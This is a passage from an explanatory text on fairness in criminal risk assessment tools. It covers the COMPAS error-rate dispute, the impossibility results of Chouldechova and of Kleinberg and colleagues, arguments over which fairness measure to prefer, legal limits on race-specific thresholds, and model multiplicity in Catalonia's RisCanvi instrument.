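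Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this. They cite a review of research on police decisions that consistently found Black suspects more likely to be arrested, and studies that found no higher rate of violence among Black people after accounting for factors such as poverty and neighborhood crime. The studies of violence help explain why rates differ, but they do not settle whether arrests measure those rates correctly, and a validation compares people with the same score regardless of neighborhood or income. The review is more relevant because an officer's bias toward a suspect would affect violent arrests too. However, it does not cover crimes for which police never identify a suspect.

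The same kind of sensitivity analysis can test Skeem and Lowenkamp's conclusion that the federal supervision tool showed little bias. In the moderate-risk category, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people had a new arrest for violence. The two groups would have offended equally often if violent offenses by Black people were about 14% more likely to lead to arrest than those by white people. If instead 50% of white violent offenders and 44% of Black violent offenders were arrested, 28% of white people and 36% of Black people in that category would have committed a violent offense, and the tool would understate Black people's risk.

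Violent arrests are a reasonable way to check whether a tool greatly overstates Black people's risk of violence, because the known errors in police records mostly understate that risk. They are still a poor basis for comparing cities or types of offense. Researchers could also use them to test the claim that fairness constraints sacrifice nothing important, by checking whether a constrained model predicts violence as well as an unconstrained one. ProPublica's data include violent rearrests, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested their models only against rearrest in general.

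## Comparing error rates: the COMPAS dispute and the conflict between fairness measures

Even with a perfect record of offending, evaluators could disagree about whether an instrument treats two groups equally, because they can sort the same people by their risk label or by whether they later offended. The disagreement became public in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants and Northpointe, the company that sold the instrument, denied the claim. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida, and both calculated their main figures correctly.

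### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and calculated error rates for 7,214 of them. The data for those 7,214 people contain the cutoff error that Barenstein later found. This error inflates the number of rearrests but barely changes the racial gap in error rates.

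The table gives ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants. A higher score is 5 or more, which covers the medium and high bands.

| | Black, low score | Black, higher score | White, low score | White, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, 805 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 44.8%. Of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest, 349 had a higher score, a rate of 23.5%. The false negative rates differed in the opposite direction. Among defendants with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score. COMPAS's separate scale for violence had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

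ProPublica also used a regression to test whether age, sex, criminal record, current charge and later rearrest could explain why Black defendants had higher scores. After adjusting for these factors, it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure is the model's result for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new arrest. His estimated chance of a higher score was about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black. COMPAS does not use race, so the difference must come from facts that the regression left out or measured crudely, such as age, which it divided into only three bands.

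*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, uses exact ages and includes only people without a new arrest. Black defendants' odds of a higher score were 2.6 times those of white defendants before adjustment and 1.7 times after. The gap in false positive rates also appeared among people charged only with misdemeanors.

### The replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company based its main argument on positive predictive value, the share of defendants with a higher score who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's own table, this was 63.0% for Black defendants (1,369 out of 2,174) and 59.1% for white defendants (505 out of 854). A higher score therefore meant roughly the same risk of a new arrest for both groups, and if anything slightly more for Black defendants.

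Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers outside the company, reached the same conclusion in their reanalysis, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the regression test for predictive bias to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's smaller file and found no significant racial difference in slope or intercept. The AUCs were 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The table shows the share of people in each COMPAS band who had a new arrest.

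| | Low | Medium | High | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest, Black | 35% | 56% | 75% | 52% |
| Any rearrest, white | 29% | 53% | 73% | 39% |
| Violent rearrest, Black | 13% | 27% | 47% | 21% |
| Violent rearrest, white | 9% | 22% | 38% | 12% |

The rates are similar but not identical within each band. The six-point gap among people rated low risk is too large to be due to chance, although some of it may come from grouping four scores together. The regressions also held age and sex constant, whereas a judge sees a single score for each defendant. The remaining differences mean that COMPAS slightly understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged.

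Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, not for pretrial defendants. They said ProPublica had treated a probability as a yes-or-no prediction, and had interpreted a racial difference with a p-value of 0.0578 as real in a sample of more than 10,000. The last objection is sound, but the error rates do not depend on that result.

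Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as high risk, as did Flores and colleagues. ProPublica had followed Northpointe's guide, according to which medium and high scores both attract more interest from supervision agencies. Flores and colleagues repeated the calculation with each threshold and got these results.

| | Score of 5 or more, Black | Score of 5 or more, white | Score of 8 or more, Black | Score of 8 or more, white |
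|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

The stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives in both groups, but it makes the Black false positive rate almost three times the white rate, instead of about twice. Flores and colleagues argued that the reanalysis cast doubt on ProPublica's conclusion, but the disparity appears in their own figures at both thresholds.

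ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concludes that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It compares only the likelihood ratios, which were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. A likelihood ratio multiplies a group's starting odds of reoffending, which in the table of outcomes were 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for Black defendants. For those with higher scores, this gives odds of 1.45 for white defendants and 1.70 for Black defendants, or chances of 59% and 63%.

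Northpointe also published smoothed ROC curves, the curves from which the AUC is calculated, that looked nearly the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica replied that smoothing had hidden the differences. Even if the curves were identical, the two groups could have different error rates, because the same score can fall at a different point on the curve for each group. Among white defendants, 52% of those who were rearrested and 23% of those who were not had scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels as higher risk. Among Black defendants, the figures were 72% and 45%.

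*The COMPAS case* (Rodà, 2025) recalculated ProPublica's table from the published data and confirmed it. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) confirmed both sides' claims with data on about 5,000 defendants. In those data, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, 22% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants had a medium or high score.

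Rodà nevertheless calls it fallacious to infer discrimination from false positive rates, because a high rate can come from having few people without a new arrest. If a tool produces five false alarms in each of two groups of 100, the rate is 8.3% where 60 people have no new arrest and 6.3% where 80 have none. But this effect explains only a small part of the COMPAS gap. COMPAS produced false alarms for 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants. If the share had been 14% in both groups, the Black false positive rate would have been 29%, well below the actual 45%.

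### Chouldechova's identity

The disputed measures are linked by an equation that Chouldechova derived from the table of outcomes. Take N people with base rate p. Of the Np people who have the outcome, the instrument labels all but the false negatives high risk:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

Among people labelled high risk, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

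false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this number by the N(1 − p) people who do not have the outcome:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation doesn't depend on how the instrument works, so the equation holds for any yes-or-no label. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the instrument has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both.

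| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% |

The formula gives the same answers: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.171 for group B. The base rate is the only input that differs between the groups, yet someone who will not be arrested again is more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B.

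A developer can match any two of the three measures across the groups, but the third will then differ. The next table shows the options for group A, with group B unchanged.

| | Positive predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 17.1% |
| Group A, matching on PPV and FNR | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Group A, matching on PPV and FPR | 60% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
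| Group A, matching on both error rates | 77.8% | 40% | 17.1% |

The arithmetic allows these combinations, but whether a real instrument can achieve one depends on how well it ranks people in each group. When base rates differ, all three measures can match only if the label produces no false positives, and no instrument used in the courts comes close to that.

Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, with the positive predictive value kept at 59%, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to about 70%. The alternative is to equalize the error rates and let the positive predictive values differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (December 2016) describes Chouldechova's attempt to do this with the Broward data, in which the positive predictive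 value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

ProPublica presented this as a way to label fewer Black defendants unfairly without losing the ability to predict crime. But a positive predictive value can rise simply because fewer people get the label. If Black defendants' error rates were changed to match white defendants' current rates, the share of rearrested Black defendants with a low score would rise from 28% to about 48%. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 69% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants would be rearrested.

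Dividing the same COMPAS data by sex gives a contrasting case. Rodà found positive predictive values of 65% for men and 52% for women. The two right-hand columns below show error rates calculated from Rodà's counts, which come from ProPublica's file of 6,172 people. The figures by race come from the file of 7,214.

| | Black | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 48% | 35% |
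| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 38% | 40% |

Men and women have different base rates but nearly equal error rates, so their positive predictive values differ. Black and white defendants also have different base rates, but their positive predictive values are more similar, so their error rates differ greatly. An evaluator who checked only one of these measures would therefore find little disparity by sex or little by race, depending on the measure.

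### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a label at a single threshold. That leaves open whether the conflict would disappear if courts used the full range of predicted risks instead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it would not. They considered instruments that give each person a probability, and set three conditions:

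- Calibration within groups: the predicted risks are calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average predicted risk in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average predicted risk in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates but don't require a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts predict every outcome perfectly.

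The main idea of the proof needs only simple algebra. If 100 people have a predicted risk of 30% and the prediction is calibrated, their risks add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every level of risk, so the risks in a whole group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average risk given to people without the outcome and y the average given to people with it. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. For the two groups of 1,000 with 500 and 300 rearrests, the totals are

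500x + 500y = 500

700x + 300y = 300

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting that into the second gives 700 − 400y = 300, so y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who will be rearrested must therefore have a predicted risk of 100%, and everyone else a predicted risk of zero. On a graph, each equation is a line, and lines for different base rates cross only at this point.

When base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so many values of x and y satisfy them. An instrument could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their predicted risk, but a judge could not use it to distinguish between individuals. A more informative instrument may fail the balance conditions even when base rates are equal.

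The proof applies to any probability estimates, whether they come from a formula that uses race, a formula that does not, or a judge. Replacing COMPAS with a different formula, or using no formula, would therefore not avoid the conflict.

COMPAS deciles are ranks, not probabilities, so the calibration condition does not fit them exactly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a version of the result that requires only that each score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. Under this condition, if the base rates differ and people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the score must separate the two outcomes perfectly.

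Smola and Smola also considered a requirement that both groups have the same distribution of scores. When base rates differ, a score that meets this requirement cannot mean the same in both groups, and it can have balanced errors only if it contains no information about the outcome. The debate is older than risk scores in court. By the 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had shown that several definitions of a fair test could not all hold at once.

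### Which group has more false positives

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that if a score means the same for both races and Black defendants have a higher recidivism rate, the imbalance ProPublica found "will always occur". This is correct for an instrument with two categories. Suppose that in each group, 60% of people labelled high risk and 30% of everyone else are rearrested. A group with a base rate of 50% must then have two-thirds of its members labelled high risk, and one with a base rate of 40% must have one-third. The false positive rate is 53% in the first group and 22% in the second.

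With more levels of risk, the group with the lower base rate can have the higher false positive rate. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% risk, while a fifth of group B have a 70% risk and the rest have a 20% risk. Group B's base rate is only 30%. A threshold of 60% labels nobody in group A high risk, but it wrongly labels 8.6% of the people in group B who are not rearrested.

Such an uneven spread of risks is unusual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. In that example, the group with the higher rearrest rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every shared threshold. Chouldechova found the same pattern in COMPAS across the range of possible thresholds, so choosing a different shared threshold would not have removed it.

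### When near-equality is enough

Nobody expects two groups' rates to match exactly, so courts need to know how large a difference the mathematics makes unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or people with the outcome have an average predicted risk of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

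f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For an error of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105, so either the groups' base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or the people who have the outcome must have an average predicted risk of at least 89.5%. For an error of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, so the theorem does not rule out near-equality for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%.

That is a weakness of the general formula, and a direct calculation gives a stricter answer. If the predictions are exactly calibrated and the averages in the two groups can differ by up to 5%, the people rearrested in the group with the 30% base rate must still have an average predicted risk of about 92%. In the highest band of the PSA's rearrest scale, only 55% of people in the development data had a new arrest, so courts cannot realistically rely on near-perfect prediction to resolve the conflict between fairness measures.

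The conflict is much smaller when the groups' base rates are close. Suppose people who are rearrested have an average predicted risk of 60% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, people who are not rearrested have average predicted risks of 40% and 17%. With base rates of 33% and 30%, those averages are 20% and 17%, a difference that many courts might accept.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied the conflicting measures once researchers allowed small disparities. It concludes that the conflict is often less severe in practice than the theorems imply. This is plausible where base rates are close or outcomes are easy to predict. Neither was true in Broward County, where the recorded base rates differed by 12 percentage points and the AUC was about 0.70. Chouldechova found, however, that allowing a small difference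 in positive predictive value made a wide range of error rates possible for Black defendants. A compromise could therefore reduce the gap in error rates without eliminating it.

Another approach is to apply different fairness measures to the score and to the label. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar on when a calibrated score can support labels with equal error rates. When it can, a judge could see a probability that means the same in every group, along with a label that has the same error rates in each. The same label would still correspond to different risks in different groups, because Chouldechova's identity still applies to it.

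### What the proofs do not settle

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness. Their theorem cannot show whether Northpointe was right to prefer predictive values or ProPublica was right to prefer error rates, because that choice depends on what a court does with the score. The theorem also does not show that the disparity in Broward County had to be as large as it was, since a different threshold for each group would have changed it. According to ProPublica, the county did not change how it used COMPAS in response to the investigation or the mathematical papers.

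The proofs also treat base rates as fixed, although a rule could change them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* analyzes a model in which people consider the rule when deciding whether to obey the law, and shows that equal error rates and equal positive predictive values can then both hold. Chouldechova's identity implies that the groups' base rates must become equal for this to happen, unless the rule produces no false positives. The result also requires people to know how the rule works before they act, which seems unlikely for a commercial formula with secret weights.

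A more immediate problem is that the base rates in the COMPAS dispute are rates of rearrest. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed nothing about how outcomes were recorded, so their theorem holds for rearrest even if police arrest one group more readily. Chouldechova acknowledged that rearrest may misstate reoffending, noting that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

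If Black and white defendants offended equally often, the theorem would allow a score to be both calibrated and balanced for offending. But Fogliato and colleagues' calculations with hidden offenders suggest that COMPAS would still not have met both conditions.

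## Choosing between fairness measures

When base rates differ between groups, a court cannot have every kind of equality at once, so it has to decide which inequalities to accept. The arguments about that choice are mostly moral and legal, but several depend on facts an evaluator can check.

### One threshold for everyone

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) weighs the violent crime that detention prevents against the harm it does. If p is a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes, then the net benefit of detaining that person is p − c. A court should therefore detain only people whose risk is above c. If detaining four people does as much harm as one violent crime, for example, c is 0.25 and the threshold is 25%. Race does not appear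 in the calculation, so the rule that does the most good applies the same threshold to everyone. Two defendants who pose the same risk then get the same decision, provided that the scores are calibrated in each group.

Rules that equalize detention rates or false positive rates generally need a separate risk threshold for each group, so a court following them would detain some defendants who are less risky than others it releases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of such rules using ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They built a new model of violent rearrest that did not use race, and set each rule to detain 30% of defendants.

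| Rule | Share of detainees below the common threshold | Increase in violent crime by released people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under each rule, the court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants. To equalize false positive rates, it would have to detain 42 people whose risk is below the common threshold and release 42 whose risk is above it. Using the common threshold avoids that exchange, but the court then detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

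These estimates are rough. They are based on arrests for violence over two years, which is longer than most defendants wait for trial. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that using arrests overstates the drawbacks of requiring fairness. The sample's small size suggests that it came from ProPublica's faulty file on violent recidivism.

Supporters of a single threshold also point out that error rates change with the mix of people who come to court, even if the court treats everyone alike. Suppose 700 Black defendants in a county would not be rearrested, and the court detains 210 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting people for fare evasion and bring in 350 more Black residents who pose almost no risk. The court releases all 350. The false positive rate falls to 20% (210 out of 1,050), although the 210 detained people are no better off and another 350 people have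 been arrested.

One weak point in the case for a single threshold is that it assumes detention does the same harm to everyone. If detained Black defendants are more likely to lose a job or a home, detention harms them more on average, and the same calculation gives them a higher threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Robert Long similarly holds that fairness means giving equal weight to the harm from errors in each group, which can require different thresholds where that harm differs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the harm could vary between people but note that it is hard to estimate. A court that wanted to account for it could ask defendants about their jobs and children instead of using race as a rough guide.

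A calibrated score can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%, in a place where 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A dishonest developer uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. If 30% of Black defendants score 40%, the court detains 30 of every 100 Black defendants and no white defendants. A developer could do the same by accident, by choosing facts that help predict reoffending in one group but not the other. An evaluator needs to check what information the developer left out as well as whether the scores are calibrated.

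### Why unequal errors might matter

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and error rates are relevant to different questions. Calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness usually concerns how a judge treats people, so Hellman considers calibration a poor measure of it. Belief and treatment are harder to separate in court, because judges act on what they believe. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with a 7 would hold Black defendants to a stricter standard.

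Hellman gives most weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that accepts several needless detentions to avoid missing one offender has judged how bad each error is, and it should make the same judgment for every group. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 3 to 2. Among white defendants, it produced 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of about 3 to 4.

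In Hellman's view, a gap like this is a warning sign but does not by itself make the tool unfair, because the ratio of false positives to false negatives also depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, 60% of people labelled high risk and 30% of everyone else are rearrested. With 1,000 people in each group, the group with a base rate of 50% has 267 false positives and 100 false negatives, and the group with a base rate of 40% has 133 and 200. The ratio is four times as high in the first group, although each label corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups.

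The warning should prompt a search for its cause, which Hellman suggests could be biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman finds a more accurate instrument the most promising remedy, even if that means using race to decide how much weight to give other facts. For example, unstable housing might predict rearrest better for white people than for Black people, but a model that cannot use race has to give it the same weight for both.

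Loi, Herlitz and Heidari call a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same prospects of benefit or harm. This principle helps to explain why the two sides disagree. If future conduct justifies detention, everyone who would not reoffend should have the same chance of release, which requires equal false positive rates. If risk justifies it, people who pose the same risk should have the same chance, which requires a common threshold. Bail law fits the second reading better, because a judge has to decide before anyone knows what the defendant will do. Defendants who would not have reoffended could still object if they belong to a group in which such people are detained twice as often.

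### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, room A gets nine heads from the 75% coins and one from the 12.5% coins, and room B gets six from the 60% coins and four from the 40% coins.

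| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
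| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |

Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts coin flips in two rooms, using the chance of heads labelled on each coin. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a coin is in, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the research, including equal error rates and equal predictive values. It satisfies only calibration, because a coin labelled 60% has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. Both rooms have the same base rate of heads, but the algorithm makes more errors in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50% and so harder to predict.

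One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but Hedden's conclusion has limits. Calibration may be necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong. Hedden also acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect how people behave. Real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar mixes of risk than the two rooms in the example.

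Critics have focused on that difference between rooms and races. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Nobody could improve the predictions for room B, but a developer might well improve a risk score by collecting better records. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A poor defendant who would never reoffend may therefore have no way to show it. Another reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that the criteria may be necessary for some of the most widely used systems, even though they are not necessary for every system.

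Hu's objection to calibration, also in the encyclopedia, is that a score calibrated by race can still be miscalibrated for smaller groups. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every possible group, so whether a score can be said to "mean the same" for everyone depends on which groups an evaluator checked.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabelled coins, where each coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Scores can be calibrated for both rooms only if they take account of which room a coin is in. Courts face a milder version of this problem when women have lower rearrest rates than men with similar records. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and drop the requirement to ignore group membership.

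These arguments are reasons to report error rates for each group without treating a gap between groups as proof of unfairness. The next step is to find out how much of the gap would remain if the scores were calibrated, the records were sound and the developer had used all the relevant information.

### Looking beyond the score

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that no choice of measure can remove the main source of racial disparity. All prediction uses the past to estimate the future. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether it comes from a formula or a judge. Mayson therefore rejects three common proposals. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the forecast less accurate without removing the disparity. Equalizing the results produces a forecast that matches neither the data nor any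 known reality, because nobody knows the true rates of offending. Returning to judges' intuition replaces a clear forecast with a vague one that is probably just as unequal.

Mayson proposes that courts predict only serious crime, and only where the data represent it fairly. Where the data do not, the prediction cannot justify coercion. This condition is hard to meet even for violent crime, because arrest rates vary so much between cities. Mayson's objection to equalizing results is weaker against a court that changes only the threshold, not the scores. The forecasts remain as accurate as before, and the court openly chooses a different response to them.

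Another approach is to weigh the consequences of detention directly. Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that respondents regarded even short jail stays as a grave harm, and that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing instrument can identify anyone risky enough to justify detention.

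The survey can be used to estimate c in the calculation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Suppose people considered a month in jail half as bad as being robbed. Detaining someone for a month would then be worthwhile only if that person had more than a 50% chance of robbing somebody during the month. The rate of violent rearrest at the PSA's highest violence score was only about 11%. If c is anywhere near 50%, courts should detain hardly anyone on the basis of a score, so how they divide false positives between groups matters less. However, the estimate depends on how people answer hypothetical questions, and some would object to trading one person's liberty for another's safety at all.

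Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, would judge an instrument by its long-term effects on racial stratification. Detention can also harm a defendant's family and neighbors, so a rule that seems acceptable in each individual case could still do great damage to a community with many detained defendants. This test is closer to what most people care about than any error rate, but it requires many years of evidence about jobs, families and neighborhoods, which validation studies do not contain.

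Narayanan suggests that calling an algorithm fair or unfair may be a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions, including the judge, the rules and the defendant's chance to challenge a mistake. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed, or to scores that defendants could not contest. Narayanan also argues that democratic politics should decide how much disparity is acceptable, and that researchers who settle the question with a formula are taking a political position without saying so.

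A county that uses a score must choose a threshold, and that choice affects the pattern of errors. Narayanan does not propose to stop measuring that pattern. In an earlier book, Narayanan and two co-authors described fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system but should never be used as constraints the system must satisfy. Narayanan also credits public pressure over disparities with some real changes. For instance, police in the United Kingdom altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods.

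### Separate thresholds for each group

A jurisdiction can bring error rates closer to equal across racial groups by setting different detention thresholds, for example by detaining white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. This leaves the scores unchanged and makes the policy easy to see. But a white defendant with a score of 5 would be detained, while a Black defendant with the same score would be released.

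That is a serious legal problem in the United States, where courts apply their strictest review when a government classifies people by race. *Reprogramming Fairness*, an article in a Columbia law journal, proposes sentencing tools with equal error rates, modelled on affirmative action in higher education. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions has made that model much harder to rely on. Banks and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford Law Review Online, warn that the Court's demand for colorblindness may invalidate laws that require, or even allow, a response to unequal results from AI.

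The law may leave more room for methods that use race less directly. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that not every race-conscious effort to reduce bias is discrimination, so courts should decide whether a particular effort is before they apply the rules on affirmative action. Hellman argues that using race in a model to weigh other facts does not always amount to treating people differently because of race. Neither argument offers much support for setting a separate threshold for each race, because two people with the same score can then get different outcomes solely because of their race.

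Courts have been more tolerant of distinctions by sex. COMPAS ranks men and women separately, so a single decile cut-off can already correspond to different levels of risk for each. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender because it improved accuracy. That reasoning supports adjustments that make scores better calibrated, but it would not support separate thresholds meant to equalize errors if they made predictions less accurate.

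### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well but use different weights, which is called model multiplicity. If one model has smaller disparities, a jurisdiction can choose it without giving up much accuracy or applying a different rule to each group. The choice still takes group results into account, so it might violate the broadest version of colorblindness that Banks and colleagues describe.

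RisCanvi is a risk instrument that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner, and staff use the resulting risk level when they advise judges on parole, review the conditions of a sentence and plan rehabilitation. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. The outcome they measured was a return to prison under a new sentence within five years, so it depended on convictions as well as arrests.

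They first searched for an accurate model that adds up whole-number points. They then looked for models whose error was within one percentage point of that of the best model found, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Repeating the search from ten starting points produced 78 models. They tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison.

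The models used very different weights but usually gave the same person the same label. Two models picked at random gave the same label to 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same label to nearly 70%. For the remaining 30% or so, roughly 560 people, the label depended on which model the prison chose. Pairs of models still matched so often because the 78 rarely split evenly on these people. If about 14 of the 78 gave the less common label in each disputed case, two random models would differ on about 9% of people overall, which matches the observed rate.

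Equal accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about 60% of people if they were never wrong about the same person. Earlier studies, including some on the COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own models agreed more because all had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's score for progress in rehabilitation. Most of the cases the models labeled differently were close to the threshold, where a small change in the weights can change the label.

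For these cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest of the models' scores, following the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. The table compares this policy with the existing instrument and with their accurate model before the search for smaller gaps (averaged over ten versions).

| People released in 2019 | Existing RisCanvi | Accurate new model | Lowest score from 78 models |
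|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates (points) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates (points) | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

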